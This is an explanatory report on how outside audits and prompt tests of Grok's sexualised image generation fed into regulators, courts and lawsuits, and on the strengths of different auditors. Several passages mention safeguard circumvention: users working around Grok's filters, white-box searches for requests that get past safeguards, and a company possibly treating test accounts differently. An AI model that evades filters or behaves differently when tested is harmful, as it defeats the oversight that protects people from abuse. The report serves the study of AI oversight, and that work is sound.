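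In the EU, the Commission's reading of Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act (DSA) already works much like a safe harbour for eligible researchers, because a platform can't rely on terms that the DSA forbids. This protection covers only public data on designated services, not prompt tests.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes that AI companies protect prompt tests by promising not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. An auditor needs both promises because a company that never sues can still end a test by closing the auditor's account. The paper suggests that companies stop abusers from posing as researchers by letting independent organisations such as universities vet applicants, or by offering a fair appeal after a suspension.

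Few companies had gone that far when the paper appeared in 2024. Several promised not to sue people who reported ordinary security flaws, such as a way to steal user data, but most of these promises did not clearly cover tests for harmful outputs. The paper listed OpenAI and Cohere, a Canadian AI company, as partial exceptions. OpenAI had extended its promise to research on model safety after seeing a draft of the paper, although the scope remained unclear.

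## How do regulators and courts use the findings?

Regulators and prosecutors have used the Grok audits mainly as grounds for opening cases, and have then collected their own evidence. By early December 2026, neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had decided whether X had broken the law. The clearest legal result came from an Amsterdam court, which gave much more weight to one video that a non-profit had made with Grok than to the estimate of 3 million sexualised images.

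An official can use a finding to notice a problem, justify opening a case, decide what to ask the company, prove a breach, or check whether a promised fix works. A rough figure is enough for the first three, because the investigation should replace it with better evidence. Proving a breach is harder because the company can challenge the evidence, and a category such as "sexualised" pictures may not match anything the law forbids.

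### Opening a case

The best-known estimates appeared too late to prompt most of the investigations. Paris prosecutors confirmed theirs on 2 January 2026, three days before AI Forensics published its first count. Ofcom contacted X the same day that count was published. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate published their estimates on 22 January, after Ofcom and California had opened investigations and the European Commission had ordered X to preserve its documents. Early news reports and the pictures themselves, which anyone on X could see, probably mattered more at this stage.

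Officials also tended not to say whose findings they had used. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) cites "widespread reports" about Grok on X as the reason for opening the case and mentions no audit.

California relied on an outside count without naming its source. The attorney general cited the count when opening the state's investigation, according to Engadget's *California is investigating Grok over AI-generated CSAM and nonconsensual deepfakes*. On 16 January the state ordered xAI to stop, and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) cites "one analysis" of "the 20,000 images generated by xAI" in the last week of the year, most of which showed people in minimal clothing. This was almost certainly Bouchaud's analysis for AI Forensics, but 20,000 was only its sample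 size. The @Grok account posted more than 300,000 images in the nine days before 31 December alone, so the state's wording made the problem look far smaller than it was.

On 23 January, 35 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia jointly wrote to xAI. The Illinois Attorney General's announcement cites an unnamed analysis that found 6,700 images an hour, which is Oh's figure. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate, published the day before, works out at about 11,400 an hour.

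When officials leave out the auditor's name, readers can't easily look up what the auditor counted. In its letter, California demanded that xAI stop creating "digitized sexually explicit material" of people who had not consented and images of people under 18 in real or simulated sexual conduct. AI Forensics had counted people in minimal attire, whether or not they had consented. Its figure was a good reason to investigate, but to prove violations the state would need individual pictures and, for adults, evidence about consent.

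The joint letter is the best public example of officials turning findings into questions. The attorneys general asked xAI how it would make Grok incapable of producing non-consensual intimate images and CSAM, and how it would remove those Grok had already made. They also wanted users to be able to decide whether Grok could edit their content. According to the Wisconsin Department of Justice (2026), they accepted that xAI's new limits seemed to have reduced the volume of these images, but they weren't satisfied. That was sensible, because a lower count on X doesn't show that Grok can no longer make them.

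### Ofcom's investigation

On 5 January, Ofcom gave X a chance to explain how the images had spread so widely. It opened its formal investigation a week later. The following week it sent X legally binding requests for information, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026). A company that answers such a request late, incompletely or inaccurately can expect a fine. Ofcom can therefore ask for the logs and internal documents that outside auditors lack.

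Nobody outside Ofcom and X can tell how much the audits influenced these requests. On 7 January, someone used freedom-of-information law to ask for records of Ofcom's urgent contact with X. Ofcom refused (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026) because the law generally bars it from disclosing what it learns about a business through its regulatory work. It also wouldn't say whether X had submitted its assessment of the risks from illegal content, which providers must complete but have to send to Ofcom only if it formally asks.

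Ofcom's "behavioural audit" of Grok on X, announced in February, resembles the prompt tests that journalists had run. A regulator that repeats such tests itself controls the accounts and keeps the full records, so it can answer a company's objections without relying on a newspaper to defend its methods.

The first specific failing that Ofcom described, on 14 October, was that accounts not verified as belonging to adults could, under certain conditions, still open pornography on X that was supposed to be behind an age check. This had little to do with the audits, and Ofcom said it was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the case. X fixed the problem as soon as Ofcom raised it.

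Ofcom then stopped investigating whether X had met its duties to protect children from harmful content, without reaching a decision. It kept the part of the case about illegal content, which includes non-consensual intimate images and CSAM. Ofcom said narrowing the case would help it finish in "a timely and efficient way", and it can return to the child-protection duties if new information appears.

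The remaining duties concern how X assessed the risk of illegal content, whether it took proportionate steps to prevent such content, and how quickly it removed it. Outside findings are relevant to all three duties but don't settle any of them. For example, the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still on X a week after its study period ended. Ofcom would still need to know which of those images were illegal and when X learned of each one.

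On 2 December, Ofcom still listed the case as open. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must first issue a provisional notice and let X respond. In a final decision, it could fine X up to 10% of the company's qualifying global revenue, or £18 million if that is more. If a company's breaches are very serious and continue, Ofcom can also ask a court to make internet providers block its site, but Ofcom said it was unlikely to do this routinely.

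Ofcom could not extend the case to illegal images made on Grok's own website and app, because the Online Safety Act's duties about illegal content generally don't cover pictures in a private chat. It said in February that it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images" by the standalone service.

Ofcom was still considering a narrower case against xAI, over whether Grok used proper age checks for pornography. AI Forensics found mostly explicit material in about 2,000 Grok conversations, which could be useful in that case. But Ofcom had no power to act on illegal images on Grok.com, however well an audit documented them.

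Data protection law applies to a picture of an identifiable person even if nobody shares it. On 3 February the UK's Information Commissioner's Office began investigating how X and xAI developed and released Grok and whether it had appropriate safeguards.

Canada's privacy commissioner reached the preliminary view that xAI may have broken federal privacy law by not building in adequate protections from the start, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), which summarises a Wired report. The commissioner had also seen no evidence that xAI's new limits were effective. This rightly puts the burden of proof on xAI, which has the logs that could show whether the limits work.

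### The European Commission's investigation

On 8 January the Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. The order should stop X from deleting them before investigators decide what to request, though it doesn't give investigators the documents. Internal messages could show what X knew about the risks before it launched the editing feature, which a sample of pictures can't.

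The Commission opened its investigation on 26 January, four days after the largest estimates appeared. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of introducing Grok's features to its EU users. It said these risks appeared to have materialised and to have exposed people in the EU to serious harm. The public evidence strongly supported that statement, but serious harm can occur even when a company has taken reasonable precautions, so the Commission also has to establish what X did beforehand.

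The DSA requires very large platforms to assess systemic risks every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Vergnolle found that none of X's annual risk reports mentioned Grok, which may be the most relevant outside finding on the pre-launch requirement. The Commission could test compliance much more directly by asking X for any assessment it made before the launch.

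The Commission had not announced a decision by 3 December 2026. Its separate €120 million fine, which partly concerned researchers' access to data, is being challenged in court. The Record's *Musk and X launch legal appeal against EU’s record €120 million fine* reports that Musk personally is among those appealing.

### Offlimits against xAI and X

Offlimits, a Dutch group that works against online sexual abuse, sued xAI and two X companies, one in Texas and one in Ireland, because it thought regulators were moving too slowly, according to Jahangir (2026) in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*. It used a Dutch procedure that lets a judge quickly issue a provisional order in an urgent case.

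Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) describes the events leading up to the ruling. On 4 February, Offlimits demanded that the companies stop generating and distributing non-consensual undressing images and child pornography (the term used in Dutch law). It received no reply at first and served its summons on 24 February.

On 6 March the companies' lawyers answered that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok permitted either kind of image. The lawyers said xAI had strengthened its filters for sexualised images of children around 4 January, and by 20 January had placed worldwide restrictions on images of real people in revealing clothing.

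The two sides met on 9 March. Offlimits said its own tests had still produced such material, but it gave no details. The lawyers asked for the account it had used, the tool, the exact prompts, the dates and the results. Offlimits ran new tests later that day and sent the companies examples on 11 March, the day before the hearing.

The lawyers' request was reasonable, and auditors should record all five items in any prompt test. But a tester who hands over exact prompts early lets the company block those prompts without fixing the wider problem. Offlimits tested again after the lawyers' denial, so it could show that the denial was wrong on the day the lawyers repeated it.

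The main evidence was a video of a real man undressing, which Grok had made from a photograph of him. The companies did not dispute that Grok had made it without checking whether he consented. The judge provisionally found that the video violated the man's privacy and the GDPR. The judge did not record whether the man had agreed to take part in the test, or how many attempts Offlimits had needed to get the video.

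Offlimits also submitted images of a girl it described as about 14. One was clearly sexualised but showed no explicit nudity. Because the girl was fictional, nobody could establish her age. The judge left open whether the image was illegal, but found that it still cast doubt on the filters. The image would probably have been too uncertain to support a criminal conviction.

The companies replied that they had repeated Offlimits' prompts and that the version of Grok inside X had refused them. The judge did not think this removed the doubt. That seems right for technical reasons too, because a generator can refuse a request once and fulfil it the next time. Grok's filters also differed between X and the Grok app, and xAI could have changed the filters after 9 March.

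The companies' arguments may have damaged their case as much as the video did. They said that it was impossible to generate CSAM with Grok, but also that it was technically impossible to guarantee full compliance. They described safeguards for X and Grok.com that apparently did not apply to the standalone app. Although xAI told the court that its filters worked, the companies admitted that they had not tested prompts mentioning under-age children, because such tests are illegal. The same law makes outside audits of CSAM risky.

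The judge concluded that the companies had not shown their measures to be effective, while Offlimits had shown reasonable doubt about them. The Dutch original, Rechtbank Amsterdam's *Vonnis in kort geding* (2026), uses the phrase "gerechtvaardigde twijfels", or justified doubts. Offlimits did not have to measure how often the filters failed. Once it had documented a failure, the companies had to provide convincing evidence that the filters worked.

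The companies also argued that users generate the images and Grok is only their tool. The judge replied that this did not matter for an injunction, because xAI controls how the image generator works and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images. Golunova (2026) notes in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* that the court also found that the companies were contributing to illegal behaviour online by not having sufficient safeguards.

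The judgment is the clearest case of an official document naming outside audits. In the summary of facts, the judge cited the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimates of 3 million sexualised images and 23,338 of children. The judge also quoted a 16 January article in the Guardian, whose reporters had turned photographs of clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis and posted the videos on X without any sign of moderation. But the judge mentioned neither the estimates nor the Guardian's test when analysing whether Grok's safeguards worked. The judge returned to scale only when explaining the penalty, noting that large quantities of images had caused a public outcry in January.

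On 26 March the judge prohibited xAI from generating or distributing sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their express consent. A second prohibition covers producing or distributing child pornography in the Netherlands. The Irish X company may not offer Grok on X while Grok violates either prohibition. The Texan company may not do so while Grok violates the first prohibition, but the second does not affect it because the judge had no jurisdiction over images of fictional people distributed outside the country.

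Each defendant faces a penalty of €100,000 for every day it fails to comply, up to €10 million. The penalties could therefore total €30 million, although The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent* (2026) and The Record's *Dutch court threatens xAI with fines over Grok's nonconsensual nude images* mention only the €10 million cap. The companies must also confirm in writing to Offlimits, the group that ran the test, how they have complied, which gives Offlimits a formal role in checking the remedy.

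Offlimits (2026) says that the ruling applies worldwide, because Grok does not check where the people in its pictures live. This is a practical argument, since the ban on undressing images covers only Dutch residents. xAI could in theory comply by recognising those residents, but it has no obvious way to do so, and a worldwide change may well be easiest.

No appeal or penalty payment appears to have been made public by early December 2026. Wired found sexual deepfakes of famous women on Grok.com in June, but these were not enough to show a breach of the Dutch order, because Offlimits would need a case involving someone who lives in the Netherlands.

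The wording also makes new tests difficult. A tester who uses Grok to undress a Dutch woman's picture without her consent has abused her, but if she volunteers, the image was arguably not made without consent. A judge might still accept a test with a volunteer, since the first ruling focused on Grok's failure to check for consent.

### Congress and the American lawsuits

The record of a House of Representatives hearing on 4 February 2026 includes the New York Times article by Conger and colleagues, which reports both their own count and the Center for Countering Digital Hate's. Members of Congress and their staff can cite both estimates, but the article's inclusion doesn't mean that a committee has checked the figures or agreed with them.

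Private lawyers have also used the estimates. In March 2026 the law firm Lieff Cabraser (2026) announced a class action against xAI on behalf of minors, apparently the case of the three Tennessee teenagers. In describing the case, the firm names the Center as the source of the figures of 3 million and 23,000, and correctly calls them estimates.

An estimate can help show that a class action has enough members. US federal rules require a class to be so large that separate lawsuits would be impractical, and 23,000 images suggest that there were many victims. But there may be fewer children than images, since one child may appear in dozens of pictures and some of the children may not exist. Each claimant still has to connect pictures of herself to Grok. Harrison Dupré reports that the abusers in the Tennessee case used school yearbook and homecoming photographs, which could help identify the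 victims.

The suit also makes claims about Grok's design. According to Lieff Cabraser, xAI had instructed Grok to assume "good intent" when a user wrote "teenage" or "girl". If proven, the instruction would be much stronger evidence of fault than any count of pictures, because xAI chose it.

Virginia and Oregon, which had both signed the joint letter in January, sued SpaceX in November. They allege that the company misled consumers about the safety of its AI products and deliberately gave Grok weaker safeguards to attract users. Prompt tests could be especially useful for the claim that SpaceX misled consumers, because a court can compare the date of a safety promise with the date of a test that contradicts it. Reuters, for instance, began its first round of tests on the day X announced new limits on editing pictures of real people.

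SpaceX answered that the people responsible had broken its rules and worked "aggressively" to get around its safeguards, which it said it had quickly tightened. Circumvention may explain some of the later abuse, but not all of the abuse, because plain requests worked in January.

Some of the evidence available to American officials comes from organisations with information that auditors cannot get from public pictures. For example, Harrison Dupré writes that, according to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, more than 90% of xAI's reports of suspected CSAM were useless because they lacked key information.

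In May, SpaceX told prospective investors that it had set aside $530 million for pending legal claims, including some related to Grok, according to InternetUA. The sum doesn't show that the company expected to lose the Grok cases.

### The EU ban on nudification tools

On the day of the Amsterdam judgment, the European Parliament voted 569 to 45 for an EU-wide ban on AI services that undress people without their consent. The Brussels Times reports that the vote came before the ruling, so the ruling did not influence it. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had also proposed adding a ban to the AI Act. The ban took effect on 2 December.

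The audits probably helped build support for the ban. By late January they had shown that a mainstream product was making sexualised images on an enormous scale, and AI Forensics had followed its measurements with recommendations to the EU. But politicians also knew about the pictures, the press coverage and the investigations in several countries, so it is hard to say how much the numbers influenced them. The argument for the ban also didn't require a precise estimate, since a legislator who thinks nobody should offer a tool for undressing strangers has little reason to care whether Grok made 1.8 million sexualised images or 3 million.

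Outside tests may be more important for enforcing the ban. A prompt test can show directly that a service still produces the images, and outsiders can check whether known nudify sites have left the EU market. Mantzarlis began checking those sites on the day the ban took effect.

### When one failure is enough, and when it isn't

xAI told the Amsterdam court that Grok could not produce certain images. One counterexample disproves a claim like that. An estimate of what Grok posted in early January would have been much less useful, because the dispute was about whether the filters worked in March. The video was also easier for a judge to assess. The judge only had to look at the screenshots and consider whether the companies disputed how Offlimits had made it, whereas the estimate depends on a sample, a classifier, a definition and a total.

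The resulting order is very strict, because a single forbidden image can put xAI in breach for the day. If people make *n* independent attempts a day to undress Dutch residents, and the filter fails at a rate *p*, the probability of at least one breach that day is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With 1,000 attempts a day, a filter that stopped 99.9% of them would still let at least one through on about 63% of days. To lower that to 1% of days, it would have to let through only about one attempt in 100,000. The judge noted that the companies would owe nothing if they had made such images impossible, as they claimed.

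Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act, which requires "proportionate" measures, and the Commission enforces the DSA, which requires platforms to consider how severe and how probable a risk is. A platform with hundreds of millions of users can meet these duties and still occasionally carry an illegal picture. One failure can't show whether the measures were adequate, because it could come from a filter that fails almost every time or from one that fails once in a million attempts. A regulator needs to know how many people the problem affected, how long it lasted and whether the company could have foreseen it.

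| Legal question | Best evidence from outsiders | Evidence the company has |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can the system still make a forbidden image? | A dated, fully recorded prompt test | Its own test results, where the law allows such tests |
| Did the platform assess the risk before launch? | Its published risk reports | Internal assessments and messages |
| Were the safeguards proportionate? | Estimates of prevalence, and failure rates from repeated tests | Logs of requests and refusals |
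| Did it remove illegal images quickly? | Repeated checks of the same links | The times of reports and removals |
| Did it harm a particular person? | The original photograph, the altered picture and the request | Records of who made the request |

An outside estimate is still useful after a regulator obtains the company's logs. Suppose a platform reports that 5% of its generator's pictures in one week were sexualised, while independent counts of the same account found between 41% and 65%. The regulator, which might otherwise have accepted the 5%, would know to ask whether the platform had used a narrower definition or left out deleted posts.

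Estimates could also affect the size of a penalty. When the Commission sets a fine under the DSA, it must consider the gravity and duration of the breach. A failure that produced millions of images in eleven days deserves a larger fine than one that produced a few hundred. The Commission should calculate the number from X's own records, because X would find that figure much harder to dismiss as a campaign group's guess.

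## How well do journalists, academics and campaign groups serve as overseers?

Outside auditors spotted the Grok problem quickly and estimated its size within weeks. They were much less able to explain why it happened, and few have kept measuring it. Newsrooms, universities and campaign groups have different strengths, but none can replace an overseer with access to the company's records.

### Speed

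Journalists noticed the problem first. In May 2025, seven months before the surge, 404 Media published an article, cited by Ding and colleagues, about Grok removing women's clothes in images posted publicly on X. The warning evidently didn't lead to a lasting fix.

Academics usually take far longer to publish. *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of Grok's text replies on X, appeared about a year after the period it covers.

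| Work | Who did it | Data ended | Published | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oh's count, reported by Bloomberg | Independent researcher | 6 January 2026 | 7 January 2026 | 1 day |
| Bouchaud, for AI Forensics | Non-profit group | 1 January 2026 | 5 January 2026 | 4 days |
| Reuters' second round of prompts | Newsroom | 28 January 2026 | 3 February 2026 | 6 days |
| Conger and colleagues | Newsroom | 8 January 2026 | 22 January 2026 | 14 days |
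| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Campaign group | 8 January 2026 | 22 January 2026 | 14 days |
| *Asking Grok* | Academics | 28 May 2025 | May 2026 | About a year |

A slower study can use a better method. *Asking Grok* collected 452,045 posts by making a separate search request for each minute of an 83-day period, because X's search interface limits how many posts each request returns. It then traced Grok's replies back to the user's request and to the post the user was asking about, which left 169,137 complete exchanges. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not have this context for its images.

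Image auditors could copy this technique if they adjusted for changes in volume. Grok's output rose about fourteenfold at the end of December, so taking the same number of images from every minute would give too much weight to minutes when it produced few.

In an emergency, though, a year is too long. Regulators opened cases within days, and X changed Grok's limits twice in the first half of January. Even Vergnolle's legal study of X's risk reports was still forthcoming on 3 December 2026, although Vergnolle was offering copies on request.

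### Skill, openness and staying power

A well-funded newsroom can match a university in technical skill. Conger and colleagues analysed 525,000 images, about 26 times as many as either Bouchaud or the Center did.

Journalists also have sources inside companies, who can provide information that no sample of images could reveal. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cites a CNN report that the surge followed a meeting where Musk expressed frustration about restrictions on Grok's image and video generation. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post article for the claim, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

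*AI auditing* (2024), which compares auditors from several fields, concludes that journalists' audits have had the most impact. It covers only two news outlets, ProPublica and The Markup, both known for data investigations, so the conclusion may not apply to an average newsroom.

ProPublica's best-known audit also shows that publishing data lets readers check a disputed finding instead of having to choose whom to believe. In 2016 ProPublica reported racial bias in COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending, and released its data. The software's maker reanalysed the data and argued that the scores were equally predictive for Black and white defendants. Academics then showed that the two sides were using definitions of fairness that usually can't both be satisfied.

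Most newsrooms are less open. Conger and colleagues had good reason not to release half a million images, many of them abusive, but they could have explained how they selected the images. Bouchaud's short report is better in this respect because it names the classifier, gives the collection date and includes a warning against generalising beyond the data. Academics tend to publish the most detail, and the 4chan study *From Celebrities to Anyone* also provides code.

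All three groups make mistakes and are inconsistent about correcting them. Indicator wrote that Oh had found about 6,700 sexually suggestive images in 24 hours, but Bloomberg's figure was 6,700 an hour, or about 160,000 a day. Indicator later updated the page to mention X's new restriction but left the number unchanged. AI Forensics clarified its figure for young people in a footnote, but the same brief misdescribed its 50,000 posts. Academic training doesn't prevent such errors, as Vergnolle's figure of "at least" 23,000 CSAM images shows.

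Few auditors have followed Grok for long. AI Forensics measured the @Grok account again after two weeks, and Wired checked Grok's website again in June, but nobody appears to have repeated the January counts regularly. Editors move on to other stories, and an academic project usually ends once its paper is published.

Legal protection depends heavily on money and status. A large newspaper can afford lawyers, and academics may get help from their universities. Academics can also apply for public and non-public data under the DSA, while non-profits are mostly limited to public data and commercial newsrooms may not qualify at all. Campaign groups seem the most exposed. X has sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, and the US government is trying to deport the group's chief executive, Imran Ahmed.

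### Do campaign groups bend the results?

US officials have mainly criticised the campaigners' motives. When Marco Rubio barred Ahmed and four others from the country, he called them "radical activists" (TechRepublic, *US Imposes Visa Bans on Five Europeans Over Alleged Pressure*). He also complained about "ideologues in Europe" (Michigan Public, 2025) and referred to "egregious acts of extraterritorial censorship" (PBS, *U.S. bars five Europeans it says pressured tech firms*). X had earlier accused the Center of running a "scare campaign".

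Sarah Rogers, an under secretary of state, wrote in a post that Ahmed was a "key collaborator with the Biden Administration's effort to weaponize the government" against Americans. LBC's *British online campaigner vows to fight US deportation threat* reproduces the post and adds that Ahmed used to advise Britain's Labour Party.

The five reject the charge of coercion. Ahmed called the visa ban "punishment" for the Center's work and accused Washington of "tyrannical behavior", according to Manchester Times' *Tech campaigner decries US ‘punishment’ after visa sanctions*. Jankowicz (2025) told Congress in *Statement of Nina Jankowicz* that the supposed "Censorship Industrial Complex" behind such work was "a fiction". Jankowicz is hardly neutral, because she led a US government board on disinformation that critics accused of censorship.

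The officials' accusations were about what the Center wants platforms to do, not its measurements. A group with a political aim can still count accurately, but the aim is a good reason to check its method.

Facebook made a more useful criticism in 2021 of the Center's "disinformation dozen" report, which Rogers's post also attacked. The report attributed most of the anti-vaccine content it had examined to twelve people. Facebook said the twelve accounted for about 0.05% of views of vaccine-related content on Facebook. It also said the Center had used only 483 pieces of content from 30 groups and had not explained how it chose the groups. This sampling objection is much weaker against the Grok count, which used a large random sample.

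The Center's broad definition of "sexualised" is easier to criticise. It produced the highest share of the three large counts, and a group that wanted a dramatic headline might well have chosen it. But the Center published the definition, so readers can see what the number covers, and a newspaper that wasn't campaigning still found at least 41% using a narrower definition.

Funding can shape what a group investigates even if nobody interferes with the results. AI Forensics says in its Grok report that it receives core grants, which support the organisation as a whole, from Open Society Foundations, Luminate and the Limelight Foundation. Such grants give a funder little direct say over one study, but a funder can choose to support groups that already share its concerns. Indicator depends on its readers, who may prefer alarming stories. There's no sign that a funder influenced any of the Grok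 counts, and listing funders in each report makes such influence easier to look for.

### Did Grok get too much attention?

Auditors tend to study what they can see, such as the pictures Grok posted in public, but much of the abuse happens elsewhere. Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) found Reddit links to 54 commercial nudify apps in their study *It Takes a Forum*. On 4chan, they found 156 LoRA files, small add-ons that adapt an image model, which users had shared to make pictures of 141 female celebrities. Someone can run such a file on a home computer without leaving a public trace.

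X also hosts accounts that advertise nudify apps. Marsh reported one such post, and X replied that the post did not violate its policies. Indicator noted in January that Wired had found people using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to make non-consensual sexualised images too.

Grok's scale still justified a great deal of attention. Conger and colleagues compared it with MrDeepFakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The comparison is inexact because a pornographic video is usually worse than a bikini picture, but Grok's total was more than 40 times as large.

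More worryingly, auditing only public outputs gives companies an incentive to avoid scrutiny by making their generators private. Prompt tests on several rival systems partly correct for this, because auditors can choose the systems by number of users instead of visibility.

### Is outside access too shallow?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known argument that rigorous audits need more than black-box access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send requests and examine the results. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's inner workings. "Outside-the-box" access, the paper's term, covers information about how the company built and released the system, such as training data, documents and internal test results.

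They argue that there are far too many possible requests to try them all, so black-box auditors have to guess which ones matter and may miss unusual failures. Auditors also can't examine a system's parts separately. When Grok refuses a request, an outsider can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or a filter in front of it.

White-box access avoids some of these limits. Auditors can use the model's internal calculations to search efficiently for requests that get past its safeguards, or retrain the model slightly to reveal abilities that the safeguards hide.

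By this standard, a public-output audit is even shallower than a prompt test, because the auditors don't choose the requests. But they do see what real users asked for, which someone studying the model's weights wouldn't.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It notes that auditors can easily query a system many times, and says the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. "Guaranteed" is too strong, since a company could recognise test accounts and treat them differently. But even an auditor who has the weights needs to test the released product, because the weights don't show what the app's filters will block.

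Outside overseers could prove from Grok's public outputs that its safeguards failed, because plain requests got past them. They couldn't tell from those outputs whether xAI had tested the editing feature before launch or what its staff had known.

### Can companies test themselves?

Companies have the deepest access, but they have reasons to overlook what they find. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues argue that internal teams can't anticipate all the ways people will use a general-purpose system, and that outsiders are more independent and have more varied expertise. They compare AI with computer security, where companies have long accepted reports of flaws from strangers.

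X's own risk reports left out Grok. According to Vergnolle, X acknowledged in one of them that CSAM was a "highly adversarial area", but rated its spread a "low risk item" and its controls "managed".

The company was more candid with investors. In May 2026 SpaceX warned them that Grok's more permissive modes presented "heightened risks", including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery", according to IBTimes UK. By then the scandal was public, and securities law penalises companies that hide serious risks from investors.

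### Regulators, paid auditors and government institutes

Regulators can demand logs and internal messages. In the Grok case, these could show how many requests Grok refused, what people made in private and when staff learned of the abuse.

Regulators are slow and may not publish what they learn. The European Commission received X's first annual risk report in September 2023 and later refused a request to release it. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, was not convinced by the Commission's general presumption against disclosure. The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman blasts EU executive for withholding key social media risk report* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman upheld a finding of maladministration. Outside auditors have much less information, but the public can usually read their audits.

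The DSA also requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. These auditors can interview staff and ask for documents. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, describes how X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, asked for a risk assessment that X said it had done, but X failed to produce it. An auditor with the same access could have asked for X's assessment of Grok's editing feature.

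In the first round, FTI was the only auditor to give a platform, X, negative opinions on its handling of systemic risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations in this area, citing the Commission's ongoing investigation, and then hired another firm, BDO. BDO gave no conclusion on duties the Commission was already investigating, following guidance from an industry group, which argues that the Commission may have evidence the auditor hasn't seen. This concern about accuracy is reasonable, but it means the public has no auditor's opinion on the duties most in doubt.

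BDO's audit was also too early to cover the surge. According to X (2025), BDO examined the period from 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025, which ended about six months before the surge. X published the results in late November, a month before the surge.

KPMG (2026), which itself carries out DSA audits, found that negative opinions across all platforms fell from 11% in the first year to 6% in the second, while positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. Platforms may have improved, but a platform can also get fewer negative opinions by replacing a critical auditor with one that withholds judgement, so the trend is weak evidence of better behaviour.

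Government testing institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, can examine models before release. An institute with access to Grok's editing feature could have tested it with the filters on and off, and might have warned xAI before anyone was harmed. But these institutes mostly depend on companies' cooperation, and have concentrated on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A test before launch also couldn't have shown how many people would use the feature to undress strangers.

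### Proposed standards

Nobody routinely audits the outside auditors. Groups that count the same account's output can partly check one another, and it helped that the New York Times and the Center published separate estimates on the same day. But neither could inspect the other's full data. Professional auditors can also be dishonest. Albert notes that a British regulator fined BDO £6.5 million in 2025 for faking audit evidence, in a case unrelated to X.

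Audits have almost no common standards. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed audits of AI as part of larger systems and found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. About two-thirds of the audits were concepts or proposals, and over half of the documents didn't specify who the auditor should be.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call assessments that rely on public information "valuable but insufficient". They want independent auditors to have secure access to companies' confidential information, with four levels of assurance. Auditors at the lower levels would still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level they could rule out serious deception, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible. They also propose accreditation and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that supervises the auditors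 of American public companies.

The Grok audits wouldn't qualify, because the auditors had no confidential access, but several of the proposed rules would still suit them. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and let the company correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. They would also state the conditions under which a finding holds. Reuters, for instance, would warn that its January failure rate may no longer apply once xAI changes its filters. Casper and colleagues add that auditors should always disclose their methods and what access they had.

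Shared categories would make different audits easier to compare. Medeiros and colleagues study synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery ("SNCII"), while the 4chan study uses "SNEACI", which covers explicit images. Neither matches AI Forensics' "minimal attire" or the Center's "sexualised". Even without agreeing on one headline category, auditors could record clothing, pose, apparent age and evidence of consent separately, so that others could recalculate the total under a different definition.

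Longpre and colleagues propose a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept these reports and legally protect the people who send them, and a central body that passes the reports to every affected developer. Such a system would be especially useful for prompts that work on several generators. In computer security, researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. That delay would have made little sense for Grok in January, because abusers already knew the method and the victims needed a warning.

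Accreditation could also do harm if governments required it for publishing. AI Forensics released its first count three days after collecting the data, and a licensing process could easily have taken months. It makes more sense to require accreditation for access to confidential records and let anyone measure what is already public.
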